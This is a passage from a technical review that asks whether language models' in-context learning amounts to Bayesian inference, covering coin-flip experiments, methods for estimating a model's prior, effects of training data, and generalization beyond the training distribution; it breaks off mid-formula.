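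Other researchers ask models to state probabilities or make judgments. *From Prompts to Posteriors* tests whether a model's beliefs are consistent with each other and whether it can recover a known posterior. It finds that models generally violate Bayes' rule when updating in context, though it predicts that models with suitable tools could already handle complex updates. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) has models decide whether to convict a defendant as evidence arrives. All the models deviated from Bayesian behavior, even when prompted to update by Bayes' rule, though the paper tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on only some of the cases.

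*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) gives more favorable evidence of Bayesian updating. GPT-4o and Claude gave posteriors close to those implied by their own stated priors and likelihoods, although the differences were statistically significant. But a close match can be easy to produce when likelihood ratios are extreme. In one of the paper's experiments, 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios were infinite, which makes the implied posterior 100% whatever the prior.

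These studies are useful for anyone who wants a model to reason about evidence, but they test implicit Bayesian inference less directly, because it concerns a model's forecasts of the next token. A model could predict coin flips well and still be bad at reporting probabilities.

### How much the violations cost

Chlon and colleagues accept that language models fail exact tests, but argue that a failure matters only as much as it adds to log loss. After 256 coin flips, two Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had an expected extra loss of just 0.020 and 0.011 bits per flip, compared with an exact Bayesian predictor. (The researchers first mixed each forecast with 1% of a uniform guess, to avoid extreme losses.)

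With so much data, simply repeating the observed share of heads would also work well, so Chlon and colleagues compared the models with that rule on shorter sequences. After four flips, the 7-billion-parameter model's forecasts, averaged over orders of the flips, were 0.134 bits closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the observed share. By 256 flips the difference had vanished. This shows that the model avoids extreme forecasts when it has little data, as a Bayesian would, but any rule that does so would also come out closer to the Bayesian forecast in this comparison.

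They also found that the model uses its count of heads to make its forecast. When they copied the part of its internal activations that carried the count from one prompt into another, the forecast moved most of the way to that of the first prompt. This result doesn't distinguish Bayesian updating from the simple frequency rule, because both need only the counts from the data when coin flips are exchangeable.

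A model with low average loss may be good enough for predicting the next item, but in a long simulation, as in the drug trial, small errors on each flip can build up and change the decision.

### Incoherent, or coherent under another prior

Falck and colleagues interpret the failures as incoherence, but a model could instead be coherent under a prior that doesn't treat the flips as exchangeable. Although their prompts described the flips as independent, pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write after such a description, and people sometimes make up the flips. If made-up flips switch between heads and tails too often, a perfect language model would reproduce this pattern and fail the association check.

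Falck and colleagues consider unusual priors. GPT-3.5's narrow uncertainty after a few coin flips would require a strong prior near the true bias, but such a prior can't explain why its uncertainty was too wide after many flips. This is a good argument against any ordinary prior over a constant bias, though it doesn't exclude priors under which the bias changes or each flip depends on the one before.

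The switching hypothesis is a guess, and it doesn't fit some of the results. Switching too often would keep the share of 1s near one half, but in the longest continuations that share kept rising. Gupta and colleagues also found discounting, which raises the probability of another head after a head, whereas expecting too much switching lowers it. If the models they tested have a prior that explains their behavior, it is more likely one in which streaks continue or coins change.

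Some prior will fit any set of forecasts after the fact, so a useful experiment has to specify the candidates in advance. Researchers could fit a few of them, such as a constant coin, a coin with an unknown switching rate and a coin that sometimes changes, to a model's forecasts on one set of sequences. They would then use the fitted priors to predict its forecasts on different sequences and at other lengths. Three further manipulations would help to separate coherence from incoherence:

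- **Change the stated source.** If the habits of human writers cause the deviation, it should be larger when the prompt says that a person made up the flips than when it says that a machine recorded them.
- **Provide evidence against the suspected habit.** Suppose a Bayesian expects 60% of neighboring flips to differ, with a confidence worth ten observations. After 200 pairs of which half differ, the expected rate falls to (6 + 100)/(10 + 200), or 50.5%. A deviation that persists at full strength would need a much more stubborn prior.
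- **Reach one forecast by two routes.** The researchers ask for the twelfth flip with the eleventh left blank. They also ask for it after each possible eleventh flip and average the two answers, weighted by the model's forecast for the eleventh.

The last comparison is the most decisive because the two routes must agree under any prior, exchangeable or not. The forecaster who expected coins from the mint to wear down gave heads a probability of 0.738 on the eleventh flip and 0.684 on the twelfth. These predictions fail the martingale check, but both routes would give 0.684 for the twelfth flip. A language model that gave clearly different answers by the two routes would be incoherent, unless it treated the blank itself as evidence about the coin.

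### The effect of instruction tuning

Instruction tuning makes these results harder to interpret, because the argument from log loss applies to pretraining but not to the tuning that follows. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only instruction-tuned models in Falck and colleagues' tests, generally did worst, and Falck and colleagues suspect that tuning made their behavior less Bayesian. Gupta and colleagues' pairs of models allow a closer comparison, in which tuning was associated with a shorter memory in Llama and Gemma but a longer one in Mistral.

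Tuning can also change what a model's probabilities represent. When a user asks a model to predict the next flip of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, always answering "heads" is right 75% of the time, while answering "heads" with a probability of 0.75 is right only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. Training that rewards correct answers therefore pushes the probability of "heads" toward 1, even if the model has estimated the bias perfectly. This would look just like the overshoot that Samanta and colleagues found in larger models, all of which were instruction-tuned. They cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-4's probabilities were well calibrated before post-training and much less so afterward.

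The chat format marks which text came from the user and which from the model, so GPT-4 could distinguish its own samples from the data. To prevent this, Falck and colleagues moved each sampled item into the user's part of the prompt before asking for the next one.

A cleaner test would give one model the same sequences in the same plain format before and after post-training. If the model overshoots only after post-training, the overshoot is not evidence against the claim that pretraining on text produces Bayesian forecasts.

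## Estimating the prior of a language model

Nobody chose a language model's prior or wrote a program that defines it, so researchers look for an effective prior, one whose exact Bayesian predictions match what the model does. They have tried to estimate it from models' answers, the probabilities models assign, and the data they simulate. All of these methods rely on assumptions that the model's behavior alone can't confirm.

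### What forecasts leave open

A single forecast shows the average of a prior but not its spread. A forecast of 0.5 on a coin's first flip is consistent with both certainty that the coin is fair and a uniform prior over its bias. Forecasts after more flips can distinguish the two. After seven heads in ten flips, a forecaster who is certain the coin is fair still gives 0.5, while one who started with a uniform prior gives 0.667.

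But further flips are not always enough. Take one forecaster with a uniform prior who treats each flip as only half a flip's worth of evidence. Another gives every flip its full weight but has a prior with density proportional to θ(1 − θ), which mildly favors fair coins. After h heads in n flips, their forecasts are

(1 + h/2) / (2 + n/2) = (h + 2) / (n + 4)

A weak prior with discounted evidence can give the same forecasts as a stronger prior with full evidence after every possible sequence of flips, so no number of flips can distinguish them. Researchers therefore have to assume a likelihood, the probability of the data under each latent task, before they can infer a prior from the forecasts. They also have to assume a family of latent tasks, because if they can choose any family, some prior will fit any forecasts.

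Average predictions give less information about a model's prior than full forecasts do. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, give an example with two priors over the coefficients of a linear function. After one observation, both posteriors have the same mean. For a certain new input, the two priors lead to the same average prediction, but one forecast has a single peak and the other has two.

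A model's choices reveal even less about its beliefs, because different beliefs can lead to the same choice. For this reason, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, looked for beliefs inside two fine-tuned copies of the language model Gemma 2 9B. Both copies recommended flights to users whose preferences they had to infer. One had learned from a Bayesian assistant's recommendations, and the other from the users' true choices. The first agreed with the assistant more often (84% against 69%), and linear probes recovered beliefs from it that were closer to the assistant's. However, a closer match in beliefs did not predict a closer match in choice probabilities, so it remained unclear how far the recovered beliefs determined the model's choices.

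### Iterated in-context learning

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, adapted a method that psychologists use to estimate people's priors. For coins, it works like this:

1. Choose a starting bias, such as 0.3, and simulate ten flips.
2. Tell the model how many were heads and ask how many heads it predicts in 100 flips of the same coin.
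3. Divide the answer by 100 and use the result as the new bias.
4. Simulate ten flips with the new bias and put the result into the next prompt.
5. Repeat for several rounds, run many such chains, and collect the final biases.

If the model samples its answers from its posterior, the final biases approximate its prior. To see why, write h for the current bias and d for the flips. Suppose h already follows the prior p(h). The simulated flips then have probability p(d) = Σ_h p(h) p(d | h), and the model samples its next answer h′ from p(h′ | d). The probability of h′ is

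Σ_d p(d) p(h′ | d) = Σ_d p(d, h′) = p(h′)

so the next answer follows the prior too. If the chain can also get from any bias to any other, it approaches this distribution from every starting point. For example, with a uniform prior and ten flips per round, the average distance from 0.5 shrinks by a sixth in each round. Chains that start at 0.3 have an average of 0.478 after 12 rounds.

Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each task with GPT-4. In one task, they told the model a man's current age and asked how long he would live, then drew the next age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan. They used the same procedure for movie grosses, the lengths of poems, the reigns of pharaohs, movie running times and cake baking times. GPT-4's distributions peaked in about the same places as those from earlier experiments with people. They differed most for the reigns of pharaohs,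 because people overestimate these and GPT-4 was more accurate.

GPT-4's priors also resembled human priors in a task about how strongly a protein affects a gene. For coins, the GPT-4 and human priors were both U-shaped, with most of the probability on coins that almost always land heads or almost always tails. These comparisons were visual because the human results were available only as published figures.

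### Chains that settle on something else

A prior under which nearly every coin is completely biased would be strange, and unlike the mild preference for heads that other language models show before any flips. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer a simpler explanation. Suppose the model has no prior and only repeats the observed frequency, answering 70 out of 100 after seven heads in ten. Chance then moves the bias up or down in each round until all ten flips come out the same, after which the bias stays at 0 or 1. Across chains, this produces a U-shape.

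The frequency rule can be distinguished from posterior sampling because it keeps the average bias constant. If the chains start at 0.3, about 30% of them will end at 1, whereas under posterior sampling the final distribution does not depend on the starting value. Cui and Yu therefore varied the starting value for six models. GPT-4o mini behaved almost exactly as the frequency rule predicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B each reached the same distribution from every starting value, but it was not U-shaped. The two Claude models' distributions were centered on 0.5, and Llama's leaned toward low values. When Cui and Yu asked about lifespans instead, all six models gave results that did not depend on the starting value.

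Zhu and Griffiths' coin results look more like the frequency rule than a prior. They estimated that the coin chains had converged after one round, but the distribution kept shifting toward the extremes. The frequency rule could produce both results if the convergence test measured changes in typical values, because the rule changes the spread but not the average. Cui and Yu did not test the original GPT-4, so this explanation remains a guess.

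Even if chains end in the same place from every starting point, the model may not be sampling from a posterior. GPT-4o's chains all ended near 1, which Cui and Yu attribute to the model avoiding predictions of zero heads, not to a belief that coins always land heads.

The method can recover the wrong prior even when a model does exact Bayesian inference. Suppose a model has a uniform prior but always outputs the mean of its posterior, (h + 1)/12 after h heads in ten flips, instead of sampling from it. Its chains converge to a distribution with a standard deviation of 0.215, compared with 0.289 for the uniform prior. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the model's prior favors roughly fair coins.

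Iterated in-context learning can't support the claim that language models are Bayesian, because it assumes that they are. Zhu and Griffiths call this the key assumption of their method. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes a later proof by Ren and colleagues that covers language models, but the proof also assumes that in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference.

### Priors from answer probabilities

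Models that reveal their probabilities allow a more direct estimate. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, assume that a model's log odds between two answers are the sum of three parts:

log odds = prior log odds + evidence in the prompt + noise

Estimating a model's prior from its answers requires knowing in advance how strongly the evidence in the prompt favors each answer. Suppose a model gives one answer odds of 4 to 1. The prior odds are 4 to 1 if the prompt contains no evidence, but only 2 to 1 if the evidence in the prompt favors that answer by 2 to 1.

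Cheng and colleagues chose prompts they believed contained no evidence. In one experiment, they gave small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random strings and asked how far each string's letters had been shifted along the alphabet. All 26 shifts should be equally plausible, yet every model clearly favored some over others. Gemma 3 4B strongly favored a single shift, perhaps because the classic Caesar cipher uses a shift of three.

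Another experiment used questions about social groups that can't be answered from the information given. Gemma 3 4B had similar scores for disability and religion on the standard measure of bias, but for different reasons. It rarely answered "unknown" to the questions about disability. It mostly answered "unknown" to those about religion, but its other answers leaned toward the stereotype.

These descriptions are informative, but when the evidence term is constant, the estimated prior is little more than the model's average answer on a log scale. Narrow error bars show that this average is precise, but they aren't evidence that the model updates by Bayes' rule, because a model that doesn't would also have an average. Cheng and colleagues call the prior a surrogate and do not assume that the models are Bayesian. They leave prompts that carry real evidence to future work.

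### How wording changes the prior

The same model can also appear to have different priors under different prompts. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) kept a few observed points of a curve fixed and changed only the verbal description of the curve's shape. Correct descriptions improved the models' predictions and wrong ones made them worse, much as a change of prior would. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Kim (2026) asked nine open models for explicit probabilities of people's choices among trips, restaurants and products. Kim questions whether every model has a single fixed prior.

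A model is not necessarily incoherent if its prior changes with the wording of the prompt. For a model that predicts documents, the wording w is evidence about the kind of document it is in, so the researcher elicits p(θ | w) rather than p(θ). For example, the coin prompts in the iterated experiments placed the model in a psychology experiment and asked it to evaluate "the bias in a coin", which hints that the coin is biased. One prior over documents could lead to different priors over coins, so an estimate made under one wording may be useless under another.

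### Checking a posterior against a prior

If a researcher can estimate both a prior and a posterior, Bayes' rule says how they should be related. Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025), in *AutoElicit*, carried out this check with GPT-3.5-turbo on medical prediction tasks. They told the model to predict like a linear model, which gives each feature, such as blood pressure, a fixed weight. The weights are the latent task. The procedure was:

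1. Describe the task without any solved examples, and have the model predict the outcomes for 25 random inputs.
2. Find the weights that best reproduce these predictions.
3. Repeat with new inputs and 100 different wordings. The resulting distribution of weights is the estimated prior.
4. Do the same with 25 solved examples in the prompt to estimate the posterior.
5. Apply Bayes' rule to the estimated prior and the same examples, and compare the result with the estimated posterior.

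Only one of five datasets gave evidence of Bayesian updating. The two posteriors agreed on a diabetes dataset but not on a heart disease dataset. For two others, the model's predictions with examples in the prompt were too far from linear for a meaningful comparison. The fifth was private, so the researchers couldn't show its examples to the model.

Unlike iterated learning, this check can provide evidence against the Bayesian account. A failure could still have several explanations, because the estimates include variation between wordings as well as uncertainty about the weights. If the model reported average predictions instead of sampling one set of weights each time, both distributions would be too narrow, as in the coin chains that report posterior means.

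### Estimating priors that are already known

Researchers can compare an estimate with the true distribution when a small transformer is trained on a known prior. Aswadi and colleagues did this with the simulation method described earlier, which estimates the prior from an empty prompt and the posterior from observed data.

For a network trained on coins whose biases were drawn from a uniform prior, the distribution recovered from an empty prompt was nearly uniform. After five heads in 32 flips, the recovered distribution closely matched the exact posterior, which has a mean of 6/34, or 0.176. This is stronger evidence than a matching forecast because the whole distribution has to match.

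Aswadi and colleagues then trained networks on finite sets of tasks, as Raventós and colleagues had done. With eight linear regression tasks, the recovered prior was concentrated near those tasks rather than spread over the normal distribution they came from. As the number of tasks grew, the recovered posterior moved toward the one implied by the normal distribution, which confirms the earlier finding without relying on average predictions. But when the network trained on eight regression tasks was given a prompt from a new task, the recovered posterior matched neither the one implied by the eight tasks nor the one implied by the normal distribution. Aswadi and colleagues could not tell whether the network had no such posterior for that prompt or its simulated data violated the conditions the method requires.

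They do not know whether the method transfers to language models. One reason to doubt that it does is that the share of 1s kept rising in the longest coin continuations that Falck and colleagues sampled. The method would have counted this drift as part of the model's belief about the coin.

### Supplying the prior

Instead of estimating a network's prior, researchers can train a network to infer a prior from its input. In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) put a set of related datasets before the dataset of interest. Each related dataset comes from a different latent task, but all the tasks come from the same prior, so the network can use the datasets together to infer that prior.

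During training, the program draws a prior, for example a normal distribution with a random mean. It then draws 21 latent tasks from that prior and generates a dataset from each. A small transformer receives the first 20 datasets, with 50 examples each, as a prefix and predicts the outputs in the last one. A usual PFN has its prior fixed in its weights, but here a new prefix changes the prior without retraining.

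On linear regression, the network nearly matched a Bayesian method given the same datasets and the correct family of priors. A similar network without the prefix did worse, especially with few examples from the new task. In logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no outcomes, this disadvantage mostly disappeared after 20 examples. We would expect this of a prior, since its influence fades as data accumulate.

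The network could have treated the prefix as extra data about the new task instead of as information about the prior. In the coin example, suppose the prefix shows 20 coins from the mint, ten that land heads about 80% of the time and ten that do so about 20% of the time. A new coin then lands heads seven times in ten flips. A forecaster who uses the prefix to learn about the mint will put the chance of heads on the next flip at about 0.8, while one who pools all 1,010 flips as if they came from a single coin will put it at about 0.5. Zhu and colleagues tested this with logistic regression by keeping the new task's data fixed and changing the prefix. The network's forecasts were much closer to those of a Bayesian who knew the true prior than to those of one who pooled the data.

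The method can fail when the new prior is unlike those in training. Networks trained only on priors with few extreme values could handle slightly heavier tails, but failed when extreme values became very common. On real temperature records from 2019, a prefix of two related datasets reduced the average log loss from −2.02 to −2.33 when the training data covered the whole year. (Log loss can be negative for continuous quantities.) When the network trained on the first half of the year and was tested on the second, the prefix raised the loss from −0.39 to 7.13.

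Researchers could run a similar experiment on a language model by putting records of 20 coins into the prompt and checking whether the forecast for the next coin moves toward 0.8 or 0.5. They would not need to know the model's original prior, only how a coherent forecaster should respond to the records. But language models are not trained specifically for this format, so a failure would not show that they lack a prior.

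### Predicting behavior outside the estimate

An estimated prior explains a language model's behavior only if it predicts that behavior on tasks and wordings not used to estimate it. Otherwise it may only redescribe the answers used to estimate it. Several studies have applied part of this test.

Zhu and Griffiths used the prior they had estimated for the protein task to predict GPT-4's judgments in the same story with other sample sizes. For proteins that turn a gene on, the correlation between predictions and judgments was 0.86 with the estimated prior and 0.85 with a uniform prior. For proteins that turn it off, the correlation was 0.79 with the estimated prior and 0.72 with the uniform one, but the typical error was slightly larger with the estimated prior (0.27 against 0.26). Using the estimated prior in Bayes' rule therefore improved the predictions little over using a uniform prior.

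Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tested predictions for longer prompts. In the simplest version of their model, there is a target task with prior probability ρ and one rival. The target gives each example a probability P, and the rival gives it Q. After n examples, the predicted probability of the next one is

[ρ P^(Kn+1) + (1 − ρ) Q^(Kn+1)] / [ρ P^(Kn) + (1 − ρ) Q^(Kn)]

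where K sets how much each example counts. With ρ = 0.01, P = 0.9, Q = 0.1 and K = 1, this is 0.11 without any examples, 0.46 after two and 0.80 after three.

Arora and colleagues trained small transformers on the synthetic GINC data of Xie and colleagues, where all five concepts were equally likely. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, consistent with the data. When fitted to the first 5% of each learning curve, the formula predicted the rest with a normalized error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the best of three formulas without a prior. This supports the estimate, although K gives the formula the same freedom that the forecaster has by counting each flip as half a flip.

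They also applied the formula to Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. Post-training appeared to lower the prior probability of harmful behavior, but not the rate at which the model learned it from examples.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, went further by trying to change the prior. They gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of answers from a persona, such as a narcissist, and measured how often it answered in the same way. They also used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the network's internal activations. Their formula for the log odds of the persona after N examples is

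b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

where b is the prior log odds, m is the strength of the steering, and a, γ and α are fitted constants. If steering works like a change of prior, it should shift the point at which the persona takes over. For example, if b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the odds become even after 36 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds reduces this to 16.

The researchers' predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behavior. But a smooth curve with four constants should do well here, because the omitted strengths lay among others in the same task and wording. Also, if the examples are independent given the persona, Bayes' rule requires α = 0, so any other value means the model discounts evidence in a way the prior doesn't explain.

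None of these tests checked whether an estimated prior predicts the model's answers to a different kind of question. This would be easy to try with lifespans. If iterated learning suggests that 50% of men reach 80 and 10% reach 90, the model should also estimate that 20% of those who reach 80 go on to reach 90. Capstick and colleagues made a comparison of this kind when they prompted GPT-3.5-turbo to state a prior for each weight in words and numbers. On all five medical datasets, the stated prior differed from the one they had extracted from the model's predictions. The stated priors were still useful. With one of them, a separate statistical model for detecting urinary tract infections reached its best accuracy more than six months earlier in the study than with an uninformative prior.

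## Predicting a language model's behavior from its training text

Researchers can predict a language model's behavior from its training text, without estimating a prior from its answers. If pretraining makes the model's predictions match the process that produced the text, latent tasks that are common in the text should have a high prior. Changing the text should also change what the model can learn from a prompt.

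### Breaking parallel structures

Few documents look like a list of solved examples. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) propose that models learn how to use examples from a looser pattern, which they call a parallel structure. This is a pair of phrases in the same stretch of text that follow a similar template. In one medical report, "mortality rates again in 2015" comes shortly before "Infant mortality in 2013". The first phrase makes it easier to guess that the second will end with a year.

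To find such pairs and break them, the researchers did the following:

1. Compute the probability that a small GPT-2 model gives to the last token of the later phrase.
2. Train the model for one step on the earlier phrase and compute the probability again.
3. Treat the pairs with the largest increase in log probability as parallel structures.
4. Replace the last token of each later phrase with a random token.

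They then continued the training of four GPT-2 models on the altered text. The test was nine simple tasks, such as changing the tense of a verb, with 64 to 128 examples in the prompt. Averaged over the four models, accuracy above chance fell by 51.1%, while replacing the same number of randomly chosen tokens reduced it by only 1.5%. For the three larger models, the scores in percentage points above chance were:

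| Parameters | Unaltered text | Random tokens replaced | Parallel structures broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 345 million | 34.8 | 34.9 | 16.7 |
| 744 million | 38.6 | 42.6 | 24.3 |
| 1.6 billion | 38.7 | 41.2 | 24.0 |

The models trained with broken parallel structures had not simply become worse at the tasks, because after fine-tuning on 128 examples of each task, they were about as accurate as the models trained with random replacements. Copying repeated phrases doesn't explain the result either. When the researchers left exact repetitions intact and broke only the other parallel structures, accuracy still fell by 37.9%, and by 81.8% on the task of copying the input.

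This is strong evidence that in-context learning depends on a particular feature of the training text. It fits the Bayesian account, but also almost any other account in which models learn to continue patterns. The models had already been pretrained on ordinary text, and the random tokens not only removed evidence but also taught them that patterns tend to break. Chen and colleagues chose this method because they could not afford to train models from scratch.

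Predicting the size of the drop could test a Bayesian account more sharply. Suppose that in some contexts the pattern continues 80% of the time and one other word follows 20% of the time. If random tokens replace a share s of the pattern's continuations, the exact forecast for the pattern is about 0.8(1 − s), while the other word stays at 0.2. The most probable answer changes only if s is above 75%. Chen and colleagues did not compare their models with such a prediction.

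### Bursty data and rare items

In an earlier experiment, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained networks on images of handwritten characters instead of text, which gave them full control over the data (*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*). Each sequence had eight labeled images and a ninth for the network to label. In "bursty" sequences, the character in the ninth image had already appeared three times. Text is bursty too, since a rare name often occurs several times in the few documents that mention it.

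Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could either memorize the labels in its weights or read them from the context. The test for in-context learning used new characters with randomly assigned labels, which made memorized labels useless. Networks did better on this test when more of their training sequences were bursty, and when training included 1,600 characters instead of 100. Both changes made them worse at recalling memorized labels. Networks could do well at both in-context learning and recall when a few characters were very common and most were rare, with frequencies close to those of words in natural language.

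These results depend on the training data, but log loss doesn't explain why. An exact predictor for the training data could label every character it recognized without using the labeled examples, and the test sequences had probability zero in training. Burstiness and rarity must therefore have affected which of several good solutions the networks reached, much as the number of tasks did in the competition between memorizing and generalizing predictors. Here too, some networks learned from context early in training and later relied more on memorized labels.

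Another experiment by Chan and colleagues does support a Bayesian account. They gave each character several possible labels but used only one of them within any sequence, so the label in use was a latent task. With ten equally likely labels, a network that ignores the context loses log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, and a single earlier example of the character removes this loss. The exact predictor has to learn from context here, and the networks' in-context learning improved as the number of labels grew.

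The training data alone did not determine whether a model learned from context. LSTMs trained on the same sequences failed to do so, although they had outperformed transformers on the synthetic documents of Xie and colleagues.

### Common tasks and probable answers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, started from the training objective and asked what it should do to a model's accuracy. They predicted that models would be more accurate when the task is common in web text, when the correct answer is a probable piece of text and, to a lesser degree, when the input is probable. They expected this even for tasks with a single correct answer, where probability should not matter. Tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks supported all three predictions. Some of the results for GPT-4 were:

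| What varied | Task | Accuracy, common or probable | Accuracy, rare or improbable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Translating into two variants of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Answer | Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Answer | Decoding a shift cipher | 51% | 13% |
| Input | Encoding text in a shift cipher | 21% | 11% |

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common in web text as a shift of 12, though the two are equally hard to decode. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence shifted by 13: "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." Given the same sentence shifted by 12, it answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

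*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* presents the prediction about answers as the result of a Bayesian analysis. For an input x and a possible answer y, Bayes' rule gives

p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / p(x)

The prior p(y) is the probability of the answer as text. It matters only if decoding is unreliable, because with perfect decoding p(x | y) would be zero for every wrong answer. Suppose the evidence favors the correct sentence over a wrong one by 100 to 1, but the wrong sentence is 1,000 times as probable as text. The odds are then 10 to 1 in favor of the wrong sentence. The input's probability, p(x), is the same for every candidate answer and cancels when we compare them, which may explain why it has a weaker effect.

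GPT-4's wrong answer looks like such a compromise between evidence and prior, because it is a fluent sentence whose first four words have the same lengths as those of the correct one. But a single example proves little, and the general pattern could have a simpler explanation. A network gets less practice with rare text, and that alone could make it worse at producing such text. Researchers could separate the two explanations by varying the strength of the evidence, for instance by corrupting some letters of the coded message. A Bayesian model's errors should shift toward more probable sentences at a rate that depends on how much evidence is missing.

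### Reasoning models

The frequency effects also appeared in OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model trained to reason at length before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024) reports that o1's accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The model often did better than earlier models, especially at swapping words within a sentence. On all four tasks that varied the answer's probability, it tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable.

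Bayes' rule can account for both the improvement and the remaining effect. If working through a message letter by letter raises the evidence for the correct sentence from 100:1 to 100,000:1, the odds in the example above become 100:1 in favor of that sentence. A less probable answer would still need more evidence, and so perhaps more tokens. But this explanation came after the results, and the paper's measurements don't test it against the simpler idea that rare text is harder to process.

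*Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) used a phonemic fluency task, in which participants list words that begin with a given letter. Word frequency was the strongest predictor of which words Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini produced. It was also the strongest predictor for people, so the frequency effect is not unique to systems trained on next-token prediction. Because the task has no single correct answer, a preference for common words is unsurprising.

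No one appears to have published a repeat of the cipher tests on the reasoning models of late 2025 and 2026, so it is unknown how far the effects persist in current models. These models can solve far harder problems, so most would probably decode a simple cipher almost perfectly. A useful test would need to use harder tasks or measure how many tokens a model uses instead of its accuracy.

### Compositional tasks

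The predictions so far concern tasks that appear in the training text, whether often or rarely. Ujváry and colleagues examined prompts that the training mixture doesn't cover, where exact Bayesian inference can be a poor strategy. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (Müller, Hollmann and Hutter, 2024) gives an example in which the prior allows only coins with biases of 0.3 and 0.6, but the actual coin is fair. After five heads in ten flips, exact inference gives heads a probability of 0.498, which is almost right. After 50 heads in 100 flips, it gives 0.600, because the posterior has settled on 0.6, the allowed bias closer to the true one.

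*A Research Question*, an undated note, asks what a transformer trained on such a mixture would do. In small experiments, Ujváry and colleagues found that transformers settled on one component less readily than exact Bayesian inference, and they compared this to tempered inference. In the coin example, a tempered forecaster that counted each flip as a tenth of a flip would still forecast 0.498 after 100 flips, and so do better than the exact predictor.

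Their second finding is a greater challenge to the Bayesian account. In the talk *LLMs, Implicit Bayesian inference and compositional Generalization*, Ujváry (2025) describes the tasks, which involve learning the rules of formal languages. Transformers solved harder tasks than they were trained on, even with prompts that had probability zero under the training mixture. Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero for such prompts, so there is no posterior for the network to match. Ujváry and colleagues conclude that no form of generalized Bayesian inference that uses only the training data can explain this behavior.

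An earlier paper by an overlapping group shows how large such effects can be. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, extended the earlier toy-language test with a's and b's to six languages and five kinds of network. Each prompt broke one of a language's two rules, and the table shows how often the completed strings obeyed the other:

| Rule that could still be obeyed | Transformer | LSTM | Chance |
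|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of a's and b's | 65.7% | 37.6% | 15.4% |
| Square brackets paired and nested | 98.0% | 54.3% | 12.7% |
| An even number of a's | 44.5% | 86.2% | 50.0% |

These figures are each network's best results during training, averaged over five runs, so they are somewhat optimistic. Even so, the transformer clearly applied two of the rules to strings unlike any it had trained on.

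A defender of the Bayesian account can reply that the prior was described too narrowly. In the language of a's and b's, the prompt "bbaab" is impossible because all the a's must come first. But the prior could also include a second language, with a weight of one in a billion, that requires equal numbers of a's and b's but allows any order. The prompt rules out the first language, so the second gets all the posterior weight, and Bayes' rule predicts that one more "a" will complete the string. Any positive weight on the second language would give the same prediction.

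Mészáros and colleagues propose a general version of this idea, adapted from Solomonoff induction. It updates its weights on the training data and gives an answer for every prompt. Its preference for simple rules fits how their transformer learned during training, first that a's come before b's and only later that there must be equal numbers of each.

The reply shows that the behavior is compatible with some prior, but that prior can't be determined from the training text because no training string breaks the ordering rule. The weight on the second language has to come from the architecture and the training procedure. A rule's general simplicity doesn't predict that weight well either. A very short program can check whether the number of a's is even, yet the transformer did no better than chance on that rule, while the LSTM did well. Ujváry and colleagues are therefore right about Bayesian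 inference from the training data alone, but their result doesn't exclude a Bayesian description that includes the network's inductive biases. *Transcending Bayesian Inference*, a related workshop paper, suggests instead that transformers learn general algorithms. That may better explain how they produce the behavior, but it could lead to the same forecasts.

A network can also combine what it has learned in a new way and still follow Bayes' rule, which makes Bayesian behavior easy to mistake for something else. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter trained small PFNs on functions that were either sine waves or sloped lines. When they gave such a network points from a slightly sloped sine wave, it predicted a sloped sine wave, although no function in its prior resembled one. The exact posterior predictive distribution did the same, because it averages over waves and lines.

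According to the same paper, this explanation has limits. Networks behaved unpredictably on inputs with probability zero under the prior. On data that were possible but very improbable, a PFN stopped following the exact posterior and copied the nearest example. *Surprising Deviations from Bayesian View in In-Context Learning* (2023) also reports that some transformers generalized to new kinds of function by departing from the exact predictor for their training distribution.

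### Post-training as a change of prior

Predictions from the pretraining text also have to allow for post-training. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier behavior. Write π₀(y | x) for the model's probability of answer y to prompt x before this stage, π(y | x) for its probability afterward, and r(y) for the reward. The objective is to maximize

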